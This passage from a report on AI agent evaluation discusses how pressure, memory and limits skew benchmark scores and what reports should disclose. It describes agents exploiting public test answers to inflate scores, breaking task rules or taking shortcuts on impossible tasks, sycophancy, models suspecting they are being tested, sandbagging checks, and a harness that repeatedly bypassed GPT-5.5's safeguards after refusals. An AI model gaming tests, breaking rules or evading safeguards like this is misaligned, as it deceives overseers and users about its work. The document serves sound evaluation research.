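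The pressure prompt that Deaconu and colleagues used on LiveCodeBench has 55 words and the neutral prompt has 8, so part of the effect could come from putting any extra text before the problem. In Cho's experiment, longer instructions with no threat lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 38 points.

To separate the two, an evaluator can add a neutral message that resembles the threat in length, position and form. The total effect then splits exactly:

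S(threat) − S(no message) = [S(threat) − S(neutral message)] + [S(neutral message) − S(no message)]

The first bracket is the effect of pressure, and the second is the effect of receiving a message at all. If a model scores 60% with no message, 56% with a neutral message and 54% with a threat, pressure accounts for only 2 of the 6 percentage points lost.

The workplace tactics provide a rough control for prompt length in the security results. The prompt that offers credit has 45 words, nearly as many as the threat, but led to significantly fewer security warnings, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For correctness, the only significant differences the researchers list are in comparisons with the short neutral prompt, so length might still explain them.

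Choosing a neutral message for comparison is hard. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) gave models short cases to judge, such as whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. In the pressure condition, the clinic director wants the antibiotics prescribed today but offers no new medical facts. They compared this with two other messages from the same director. In one, the director asks the review panel to record whichever decision the evidence supports, and in the other, only to receive the decision once the panel has recorded it.

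They measured the effect of pressure as the chance that an answer under pressure is closer to what the director wants than an answer under the comparison message, minus the chance of the opposite. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 36 cases, with 95% intervals:

| Comparison message | Effect on the model's verdict | Effect on the action it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | −0.130 (−0.205 to −0.066) | −0.039 (−0.125 to 0.046) |
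| Send me the decision | +0.082 (0.012 to 0.150) | +0.259 (0.156 to 0.355) |

The pressure message is the same in both rows, but it seems to push the model's verdict away from what the director wants when compared with the first message, and towards it when compared with the second. The first message, a request to follow the evidence, evidently changes the model's answers by itself, so it makes a poor baseline. Guo and Cui use the second message for their main results. It keeps the sender and form of the pressure message without favouring either conclusion, and in the antibiotics case both happen to be 29 words long.

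They also found that a net effect can be misleading. When they told Gemma3-12B to disregard pressure, its probability estimates moved about 9 points less towards the stakeholder's view on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. But the average size of the shifts in either direction grew by about 7 points, because the model often moved away from that view instead. The instruction would have seemed to make the model steadier if they had looked only at the net effect.

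### When the user watches a score

An agent that can edit files may respond to pressure in ways that a model answering a question cannot. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user judges an agent's work by a single number. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices or marking diseased plants in photographs. In each, the agent starts with a weak program and has to improve its predictions.

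The agent's files include a *public* set of test examples with the correct answers. A second, *private* set stays hidden. After each round of work, a simulated user reports the score on the public set and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A better program should raise both scores. The agent can also raise only the public score by using the public answers, which the researchers call *exploitation*.

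They ran 13 models three times on each task, 1,326 runs in all, and found exploitation in 403. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for the model families fit the lower figure.) It occurred in every task. The rates for the two GPT-5.2 models and the last row of this table follow from the published averages:

| Model | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% |
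| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% |
| Five Claude models | 27% on average |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models | 4% on average |

These rates depend on the test conditions as much as on the models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat about a seventh as often in AISI's cybersecurity tests as in AgentPressureBench, where the answers were among the agent's own files and the user kept asking for more.

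GPT-5.4 was also the final judge of which runs were exploitative, including its own. Four human annotators checked a sample of 214 rounds, and the model agreed with their majority on 197. In 15 of the other 17, it missed exploitation that the majority had found, so the true rates of exploitation may be somewhat higher.

Models with better private scores tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. Since the 13 models come from only four families, the correlation could reflect how certain companies train their models more than it reflects ability. The private scores also understate what some models could do, because a run ended once the public score was perfect. GPT-5.4's runs often ended early for this reason, which left it little time to improve its program.

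All the main runs used the same demanding tone. To find out whether the tone mattered, Chen and colleagues ran four of the strongest exploiters on three tasks, once for each combination:

| Tone | Example | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Firm | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
| Demanding | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
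| Abusive | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the friendly and demanding tones about 4% of the time. The drop under abuse is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one that large about a fifth of the time. The private scores were best by far under the friendly tone. Even the friendly user asked for a higher score after every round, so the experiment compares ways of urging an agent on and has no condition without it.

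A clear rule made more difference than tone. Under the default instructions, all 12 runs eventually exploited the public answers. When the researchers described the answers as part of a held-out test, 9 did. When they explicitly forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, only 1 did.

Two of these runs show what the ban changed. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private on a Russian text task. With the ban, it considered the same shortcut, reread its instructions and did not use it. It then scored 0.97 on both, so the ban did not lower its private score. Claude Opus 4.6 received only the softer description on a task with historical Japanese writing. It concluded that it should not train on the answers, but then used them to fill in its submission, and scored 1.00 in public and 0.01 in private.

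The agent's default instructions were to focus on improving the score while respecting the terms of the task, and they included no rule about the answers. Some of the exploitation may therefore come from unclear instructions. To test whether an agent breaks rules under pressure, an evaluator has to state the rules first.

### When honest work cannot reach the goal

Before building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues tried a simpler version in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted people's incomes from census data. The user set a target of 95% accuracy. In all ten runs, the models exploited the public answers and reached 100% public accuracy, while their private accuracy stayed near 81%. They probably could not have reached the target honestly, so the experiment partly tested how they respond to an impossible goal.

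Jiang and Tang set such goals deliberately, as in their trip that an agent can complete on time only by breaking the rule against flying. They compared these high-pressure tasks with low-pressure ones. The first figure in each cell of the table is for low pressure and the second for high pressure:

| Model | Share of rules followed | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 61% → 69% |
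| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | 66% → 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% → 40% | 48% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 12% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 32% | 13% → 9% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. The researchers conclude that agents trade safety for success, and GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion. A benchmark that recorded only whether GPT-4o reached the goal would show an 8-point improvement. But Gemini and the smaller Qwen model reached fewer goals under pressure, so their results look more like a general decline. The changes for Llama and the larger Qwen model in the last column are too small to interpret without repeat runs.

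Telling GPT-4o to review its own plans for violations did not help, and its rule-following fell slightly more with this step than without it. Hiding the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that plans worked somewhat better, and reduced Gemini's fall from 22 points to 13.

The high-pressure tasks differ from the low-pressure ones in substance as well as tone, so the table can't show how much the urgent words contributed. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, kept the tasks fixed and varied only the messages. He gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks with restrictions that no correct program could satisfy, such as finding the largest number in a list without going through it. After the first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. Six of them are shown here, with 20 runs each:

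| Follow-up message | What it contains besides tone | Runs with shortcut language | Runs that admitted the problem | Runs that passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | A request for the most truthful answer | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Shame at the first failure | Nothing | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Senior leaders are watching | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The project may be cut | News that nobody is checking the hidden tests | 2 | 2 | 9 |
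| The system is down | A request for something that works on the visible tests | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| "Pressure" | Permission for a narrow shortcut | 11 | 0 | 5 |

The message labelled "pressure" led to by far the most shortcut language, but it is the only one that explicitly permits a shortcut. The messages about shame and about leaders watching, which add only tone, led to none. The calm message urges honesty, so it isn't neutral either. Usman concludes that permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

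The results in the last column are stranger, because no program could do these tasks while obeying the restriction. With senior leaders watching, 9 of 20 runs passed the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 20 after the calm message. The tests check only a program's output, so the passing programs had presumably ignored the restriction. A published pass rate would have risen from 5% to 45% even though the model solved no task as stated. Hidden tests can detect that an agent has used the public answers, but not that it has broken a rule they don't check.

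Larger models took shortcuts on impossible tasks too. In one small experiment, four models had to write a program that sorted a list within a time limit, which could be too short for any program to meet without cheating. The 24 scenarios combined four time limits, three levels of threat, up to replacement by another AI, and instructions that either banned tampering with the tests or didn't mention it. Each model attempted each scenario once.

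No model took a shortcut when the task was possible. GPT-5 mini took one in all 12 impossible scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in 10, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 2. Threats seemed to make shortcuts slightly more common for three of the models, but impossibility had a much larger effect. Every model broke the ban at least once, whereas a ban worked almost perfectly in AgentPressureBench. This may be because agents in AgentPressureBench could still improve their score through ordinary work, while the only honest outcome in the impossible scenarios was failure.

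The experimenters then toned down the dramatic language, removed phrases that encouraged creative solutions, and added a third, stricter ban. Opus 4's shortcuts fell from 10 to 1, although there were now 18 impossible scenarios. Gemini's stayed at 10, and Llama's rose from 2 to 5. These counts are rough because each scenario was run only once. Still, Opus 4's drop is large enough to suggest that much of its earlier behaviour depended on incidental wording.

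### How shortcuts change the score

Because pressure can change how an agent earns its passes, its measured effect depends on the scoring rule. In this invented example, an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks with a neutral message and the same 100 with a threat:

| | Genuine passes | Shortcuts | Score if shortcuts count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 52 | 2 | 54 | 52 |
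| Threat | 46 | 14 | 60 | 46 |

The threat raised the agent's score by 6 points if shortcuts count as passes and lowered it by 6 points if they count as failures, even though the agent's actions were the same under both scoring rules.

METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours when shortcuts counted as successes and about 6 hours when they did not, so the first estimate is slightly more than double the second. At the pace AISI estimated for cybersecurity tasks, the difference between the two scoring rules equals about five months of progress.

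The lower figure, which counts shortcuts as failures, can understate what the model can do. An agent that takes a shortcut on a ten-hour task might have finished it honestly if the shortcut had not been there, though counting the run as a success may overstate the model's ability. An evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again to find out. For a firm that will use the agent as it is, the lower figure is more useful because a shortcut leaves the work undone.

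METR did not vary the pressure in these tests, so its two figures don't show that pressure caused the shortcuts. AgentPressureBench suggests that pressure could affect the number of shortcuts, since the same four models used exploits sooner when the user was more demanding. Two evaluators with the same tasks and harness might then get different horizons because one wrote sterner instructions, and the gap would be larger if neither reviewed the transcripts.

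### From staged threats to real work

The studies of accuracy used models much weaker than the current best ones. Deaconu and colleagues tested mostly Llama models, and Guo and Cui tested models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. None of these models could run its code and try again, as an agent can. An agent that writes a worse first draft under threat may fix it when the tests fail. A drop in single-attempt accuracy could then disappear from the agent's final score, or show up only as extra steps. The drop could remain if a deadline or token cap leaves no room for those steps.

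Tests on small models may underestimate how often stronger models take shortcuts. The strongest models in AgentPressureBench were among the heaviest exploiters, and in Jiang and Tang's tests, the two models that followed the most rules under low pressure also declined the most under high pressure. In a comparison by Usman, a model with 2 billion parameters admitted that a task was impossible in 15 of 20 runs after the calm message, compared with 8 of 20 for a smaller model. After the message that permitted a shortcut, the larger model's advantage in honesty mostly disappeared, and the two models used shortcut language in 7 and 8 runs.

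No real client or job was at stake in any of these experiments. Jiang and Tang consider their results a conservative lower bound on what would happen if real money or safety were at stake. That is possible, but the results could err in either direction, because a model that treats a threat as fiction may play along, or may behave more honestly because the scenario looks like a test of honesty. In the sorting experiment, Opus 4 wrote in 8 of its 24 runs that the situation looked like a test, and it took a shortcut in 5 of those 8. When the experimenters later asked it to consider whether the scenario was real, it concluded in 29 of 36 runs that the scenario was a test and took no shortcuts in any of them.

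AgentPressureBench relies less on fiction than the others. Its user makes no threats and just wants a higher score, as many real users do, and the agent really can raise that score without improving the program. Its results should therefore apply best to work where someone watches a score but rarely reads the code, and where the agent can access the answers.

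## What happens when pressure and memory change together

Studies of pressure mostly give the agent no notes from earlier tasks, and studies of memory mostly don't hurry or threaten it. A firm whose agent has both notes and deadlines can't predict its score by adding up the two effects. In an invented example, an evaluator gives the invoicing agent 100 repairs under each of four conditions:

| | No memory | Memory |
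|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 40 | 55 |
| Pressure | 36 | 62 |

An evaluator who changes one condition at a time never sees the 62. Pressure costs 4 points and memory adds 15, so the expected score with both is 40 − 4 + 15 = 51. The real score is 11 points higher, and those 11 points are the interaction:

(62 − 55) − (36 − 40) = 7 + 4 = 11

Pressure lowers the score by 4 points without memory and raises it by 7 with memory. This could happen if a hurried agent without notes skips the readme and gets the units wrong. An agent with memory already has a note that the firm stores amounts in cents, so the deadline may only stop it from wasting tokens on rechecking. Scores near 0 or 100 have little room to move, which could shrink the effect of pressure but couldn't reverse its direction.

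Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the noise of four scores. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error is about 5 points for each score and about 10 for the interaction, so the 11-point interaction here could easily be chance. An evaluator would need roughly 600 attempts per cell to detect an interaction of that size 80% of the time.

Very little published work tests real agents under all four combinations of pressure and memory. Most relevant experiments vary either something close to pressure, such as a limit or a request to keep going, or something close to memory, such as a fresh context.

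### Remembering how to resist

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the invented one, but it measures whether agents follow rules, not how many tasks they solve. The experiment gave three models multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, in which some options broke the rules. Each dilemma came in four versions: no explicit pressure, urgency, pressure from a manager, and an argument that the rule was illegitimate.

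The researchers ran every version with and without a stored identity and memory. The identity described a compliance-aware assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory held three past episodes of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager who wanted to skip a verification step. After the agent chose an option, it received a second message challenging its decision. Another model then judged whether the agent's final choice followed the rules.

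The table shows how many percentage points the stored material added to the share of compliant choices, with 95% intervals for Gemma:

| Pressure | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemma4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 | +4.1 (0.8 to 8.3) | +3.3 |
| Urgency | −1.6 | +6.7 (1.7 to 13.3) | +5.1 |
| Manager | −0.1 | +2.5 (−0.8 to 5.8) | −1.7 |
| Rule not legitimate | +2.5 | +10.0 (3.3 to 18.3) | −1.8 |
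| All versions | −0.2 | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | +1.2 |

Gemma gained significantly in three of the four versions, while GLM and DeepSeek did not gain significantly in any. Each cell has 120 runs per condition, five on each of 24 items, so the runs provide less information than 120 runs on different items would.

Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, and they call the breakdown by pressure type exploratory. If the stored material had no effect, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result 46% of the time. A strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by twelve. Judging by the published intervals, only Gemma's 10-point gain would come close to meeting that stricter threshold. The evidence for Gemma's overall gain of 5.8 points is much stronger.

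Even for Gemma, the results don't establish that the effect of memory depends on pressure. The stored material helped Gemma by 5.9 points more when someone attacked the rule than when there was no explicit pressure (the "none" version), but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the material may help about equally in every version. The "none" version also wasn't free of pressure, because it included the message challenging the agent's decision.

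There is better evidence that the effect of memory depends on the model. Gemma followed the rules least often of the three models without the stored material (in about 91% of runs) and most often with it (97%). The experiment can't show how much of this change came from the memories, because the researchers always added them together with the identity.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons, which Kang and colleagues did not do. A memory system called Acontext produced a small, significant gain when the researchers pooled their results across models. After they corrected for nine comparisons, it produced no significant gain with any single model.

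The memories in Kang's experiment all recorded successful resistance, and other memories might make an agent more likely to give in to pressure. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports how often assistants with memory were sycophantic, going along with a user's mistaken view. With the memory system Zep, the rate on a set of moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant in the stored conversation had supported the user's mistake, and 15.7% when it had pushed back. With every memory system, the rate fell sharply when the user admitted the error in the stored conversation. An evaluator who starts an agent with a history of real conversations may therefore add pressure without writing any into the task.

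### Urging an agent on or starting afresh

Pressure can also be a demand to continue, and an evaluator can change an agent's memory by clearing its context. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, a June 2026 post by Fulcrum, a group that studies long-running agents, an agent has to learn what a judge model rewards without seeing its scoring rules. The agent writes a prompt, a second model uses it to write poems, and the judge scores them. Each scored poem uses one *label* from a fixed budget. The agent can stop at any time, and its final prompt then has to work on new topics. Scores are relative to the gap between a prompt written with no guidance and one written with access to the rules.

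In follow-up experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, larger budgets led the agent to use more labels but a smaller share of what it had. The researchers therefore separated how much of the budget an agent uses from how well it uses it. In simplified form,

gain in score = labels used × average gain per label

For example, an agent improves by 0.4 if it uses 2,000 of its 10,000 labels and gains 0.0002 from each. It could improve by 0.6 by using 3,000 labels with the same gain per label, or by gaining 0.0003 from each of the same 2,000.

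The researchers tried several ways to improve one or both of these:

| Change | Effect on labels used | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that high scores are possible | No increase | Higher |
| Tell it to work harder each time it submits | Most runs stopped using labels early | Below the best methods |
| Block submission until it has spent 95% of its labels | Nearly all used | Little gained from the extra labels |
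| Replace it with a fresh agent each time it submits | More used | Among the highest |
| Compact its context every 40,000 tokens | More used | Among the highest |

The label counts are for a budget of 10,000, but the message about high scores was also tested at other budgets. It said that some prompt could score about 9 on the judge's scale and that 4 was far below the best. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and 1,000 labels, adding only this message raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

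The message encouraged the agent, but it also included the fact that 4 was not the limit. An agent stuck at 4 might reasonably think it was. The researchers also tested a long instruction to try really hard that did not mention the task, and it did not help. The information about the task therefore probably mattered more than the encouragement, although the two messages differed in other ways.

Urging the agent to keep working usually failed. Each time the agent submitted a prompt, the harness saved the prompt and told the agent to "work harder" and keep looking for improvements. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually reported that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further, and stopped using labels. On average, these runs had more than half of their label budget left.

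Blocking submission got the agent to use its labels, but the agent didn't learn much from them. Late in the run, it retested prompts on very large batches of poems, apparently just to reach the 95% mark. An evaluator who looked only at the number of labels used would have counted this as a success.

A fresh agent received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. To check whether this helped only by using more labels, the researchers tested it with the budget of 1,000, which agents already used almost completely. They ran five agents in turn, telling each one that it had 200 labels and starting the next when those ran out. Scores rose even though the total number of labels used barely changed. This method and frequent compaction each used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the same prompt alone, so the agents were thinking more about each result.

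The urged agent and the fresh agent both got another chance after submitting. The urged agent kept its history, including its reasons for stopping, and was told to work harder. The fresh agent started with a shorter context and wasn't told to work harder. Because the agents differed in both history and instructions, the comparison can't show which difference caused the urged agent to give up. Two more sets of runs would separate the effects. One would tell a fresh agent to work harder, and the other would give an agent with its full history only a neutral invitation to continue.

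The experiments hint that pressure and memory interact. Handing over to a fresh agent helped even without the message about high scores, but the researchers think the message amplified the effect of the harness changes. Combining the handover with a prompt that included both this message and strategy advice roughly doubled the score at every budget. These gains all come from a task of guessing a hidden taste in poetry, and Opus 4.6 was both agent and judge in the main experiments, so they may not carry over to software repair.

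### When the context window is nearly full

A limit on memory can put pressure on an agent. Anthropic describes models that begin wrapping up their work as they approach what they believe is the end of their context window, which it calls "context anxiety". This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction did not solve it, and Anthropic's engineers had to hand the work to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so they stopped doing this.

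Poor estimates of the work ahead may be part of the cause. In *Lost in Context* (2026), models that showed context anxiety overestimated how many tokens a problem would need by about 24%, while models that attempted problems without showing it underestimated by 19%.

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) varied the size of the context and the way the agent managed it in the same experiment. They compared automatic compaction with a set-up in which the model chose what to summarise and when, and could retrieve the original text later. They tested both with context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, using 90 questions that required searching documents about US government finances.

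With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% under automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 scored 41% and 43%, respectively. The gains from self-managed context shrank as the limit rose, so the memory method and the token limit interacted. *MemGym* (2026) also reports that memory helps more as the amount of material grows. It uses "pressure" to mean this load, rather than urging or threats directed at the agent.

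Claude Opus 5.5 did worse when it managed its own context, though the gap closed once the context limit was large enough. It compacted any of its context in only 4% of tasks. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning about space by giving its final answer, while the other three models usually compacted and kept working.

Only the models that managed their own context received these warnings and a live gauge of how full the context was, so the comparison changes both the memory method and the messages about running out of space. Opus 5.5 might have done better managing its own context without the warnings, or worse under automatic compaction with them. Devoto and colleagues could test this by running automatic compaction with the same gauge and warnings.

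### Extra time helps only some agents

More time eases a deadline, but an agent must also be able to use that time well. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of five conditions: the information supplied, the use of reasoning, the strength of the request to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. They ran each combination five times on four scientific tasks.

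In three of the tasks, the agent had to find and operate a specialist model that was better at the job than the agent's own language model. The main score is the share of that gap the agent closed, so 0 means no improvement over the language model alone and 1 means matching the specialist. The table shows how the average score changed when the time limit rose from 5 minutes to 20:

| Model | All finished runs | Combinations with a finished run under every limit |
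|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.067 | −0.045 |
| Middle | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| Largest | +0.025 | +0.036 |

The effect of a longer time limit also depended on what information the agent had. In one task, agents estimated galaxies' redshifts, a measure of how far their light has stretched, from images. The task was scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With no extra information, the score fell from −0.43 to −0.71 as the time limit increased. When the agent knew how to load and call the specialist model, the score rose from −0.61 to −0.38. With a full recipe, it was 0.75 under every limit. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time lets an agent without the information or ability it needs continue with an unproductive approach until it submits something.

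The losses are less certain than they appear in the table. Runs that exceeded the limit received no score, so a longer limit may lower the average just by letting weak runs finish. Among combinations with at least three finished runs under every limit, the smallest model scored 0.81 with the short limit and 0.82 with the long one. The interactions between time and model size and between time and information were each statistically significant on only one of the three tasks.

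For the three open models in the main experiment, information mattered more than time on every task, but for Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more.

Persistent memory was not one of the five conditions, though a note from an earlier task could supply the same information as the recipe. The researchers did vary whether the agent kept its reasoning from one step to the next, but they don't report how that interacts with the time limit. Someone could check this using the 18,240 runs they published. But neither the published system prompt nor the sample task mentions a time limit, so the runs may show how memory interacts with a cut-off but not with a deadline the agent knows about.

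## What reports must state for runs to be comparable

Anyone comparing another run with those published by Wiedmann and colleagues needs to know whether the agents had information about their time limit. Readers who only want the average score don't need this detail. Evaluators can't report everything about a run, so they have to choose what to include based on what they claim the score shows.

### Start from the claim

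In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up for each:

| Claim | Set-up | What to report besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: an agent can do this kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | Harness, tools, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair test of the claimed ability |
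| Controlled comparison: one system beats another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared set-up, each system's token use or cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard testing: the protections hold against an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards in force, the method of attack, its harness and its budget |

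A report on safeguards has to describe the attack used to test them, as AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows. AISI's experts used Codex to build a harness that inserted a reusable trick for getting past the safeguards and kept applying it after the model refused. The harness obtained prohibited material on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. If the experts had typed in the requests by hand and failed, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompting. OpenAI also warns that an attack with an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is.

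OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, and it suggests Codex CLI, the open-source version, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The baseline request is reasonable because many customers use the models in Codex. It may also go against OpenAI's interest, since a stronger test of dangerous abilities could make a release harder to justify. Using Codex CLI as the shared harness is riskier, because MiniMax M3 solved only half as many repairs there as in OpenCode, and a ranking based on Codex CLI alone could be unfair to a rival. Evaluators who use it to compare companies' agents should add at least one harness that OpenAI didn't make.

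The playbook does not settle how to test what a model tends to do, so an experiment on whether threats make an agent cheat fits none of the three rows. To measure the effect of a threat, the experiment needs to compare runs of the same model that differ only in whether the agent receives the threat or a neutral message.

OpenAI wants evaluators to explain, for any claim, how they looked for five problems. Shortcuts and *contamination* (the model has seen the answers in training or finds them online) raise a score. Refusals and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) lower it, and broken tasks can move it either way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it learn that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test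 of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. That suspicion makes its correct answers less reassuring.

### What published reports leave out

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to choose between two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about 10 points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which to cite. The two scores came from different harnesses, and the official harness had since changed under the same version label.

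They then read twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older tests in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
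| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures, counted by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact software on the test machine. Some gave a label for the software, but its maintainers can later attach the same label to different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend a *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the software itself, so it changes whenever the software does.

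Based on the paper's own scores, the harness field raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it. The paper suggests instead that the field lowers the average.

A single auditor scored every paper once, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. The AgentBench paper got full marks for model settings although it omitted the random seed, the software that ran the open models and the date. The SWE-bench paper had similar omissions but got half marks. Still, raising three of the agent papers' marks by half a point would add only 0.04 to their average, far too little to close the gap. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. There were only twelve, and most of the scores people compare come from later papers and product launches, not from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

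Every zero in the audit was due to missing details, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. They conclude that having harnesses save these details automatically would help more than stricter peer review. Their patches to do this for two existing harnesses are about 30 lines each.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated check of about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Every agent result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 17% on average.

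The original reports may include some details that were not carried into the database. McFadyen and colleagues found a token limit in about a third of the sources they checked, so a figure of 100% missing probably reflects gaps in data collection as well as in the reports.

Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 contained results that differed by more than 5%, the threshold at which the system flags a conflict. That threshold doesn't account for chance. If the outcomes of 13% of tasks change between identical runs, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, two such runs of 100 tasks will differ by more than 5 points about one time in eight.

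### Two proposals for fuller reports

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a *Harness Card*, which describes the harness in seven layers:

- **Execution:** the machine, network access, and limits on steps and time
- **Tools:** the list of tools and how errors reach the model
- **Context:** the size limit, how the harness shortens or retrieves text, and persistent memory
- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop, retries and stopping rule
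- **Observability:** which logs the evaluator keeps
- **Verification:** how the harness checks the agent's output
- **Governance:** what the agent may do and when it needs approval

Because they fully specified their own experiment, readers can rule out a larger context window as the reason the improved harness scored higher than the minimal one. The improved harness let the model read only 32,000 tokens at once, while the minimal one allowed about 200,000. The two harnesses also differed in several other ways, so readers can't attribute the gain to any one change.

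The card's required fields omit the instructions the model receives and its reasoning setting. Two runs could therefore have identical cards even if only one agent had read that the client would sue. The researchers list model settings separately, but for their own experiment they report little more than the provider's default configuration, an output cap and a timeout.

They also propose taking measurements during a run. One is *context retention*, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in the context at each step. For the invoicing agent, it would have dropped when the harness discarded the readme, pointing to the cause of the failure. They have not yet tried these measurements on their own runs.

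Reuel and colleagues built a broader system that combines existing records of benchmarks, runs and models. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat it are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports disagree. The system deliberately lets evaluators leave fields blank and still have a usable card, because they have rarely filled in long forms by hand. But its check for whether an agent test can be repeated requires only the randomness setting, the output limit, the harness, and the evaluation plan and limits, so a result could pass even if the report didn't mention that the agent started with a thousand saved notes.

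Reuel's system is more useful to a buyer looking at hundreds of scores, because it can show immediately that two organisations disagree. A researcher trying to explain one disagreement needs something closer to the Harness Card. Neither explicitly requires reports to state what the agent's memory held at the start or the order of the tasks, both of which can matter when an agent keeps its notes from one task to the next.

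### A record for two runs

One page is enough to record the conditions in these experiments. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each test their own model on the same 100 repairs to small firms' software. Laboratories A and B report scores of 60% and 74%, and B claims to have the better model.

| Condition | Run A | Run B | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grader | Version 1.2, all 100 tasks | Same | None |
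| Model, host and dates | Model A, own servers, 9–10 November | Model B, own servers, 9–10 November | Intended difference |
| Reasoning setting | High | High | None, if token use is similar |
| Harness and tools | Version 2.1, command line and editor | Same | None |
| Full instructions | Standard text | Standard text and a threat that the client will sue | Blocks it |
| Memory within a task | Drops the oldest text; discards reasoning | Summarises old text; retains reasoning | Blocks it |
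| Memory between tasks, and task order | Starts empty, wiped after every task | Starts with notes from 40 earlier repairs, never wiped; tasks in date order | Blocks it |
| Limits | 2 million tokens; agent not told | 5 million tokens; agent not told | Fixable from logs |
| Attempts and feedback | One submission, no feedback | Same | None |
| Machine | 4 GB of RAM reserved, 12 GB hard limit | Same | None |
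| Exclusions | 3 crashes, counted as failures | 5 crashes, left out | Fixable from logs |
| Shortcut checks | Staff read all passes and failed 2 | None | Fixable from transcripts |

Laboratory B can correct part of its score without running anything again. Its 74% is 70 passes out of 95 tasks, because it left out the 5 that crashed. Counting those as failures, as A did, gives 70 out of 100. According to the logs, 3 of the passes came after the agent had used 2 million tokens, and removing them leaves 67. Staff then read the logs of the remaining passes and find 2 that used shortcuts, which lowers the score to 65 and B's lead over A from 14 points to 5.

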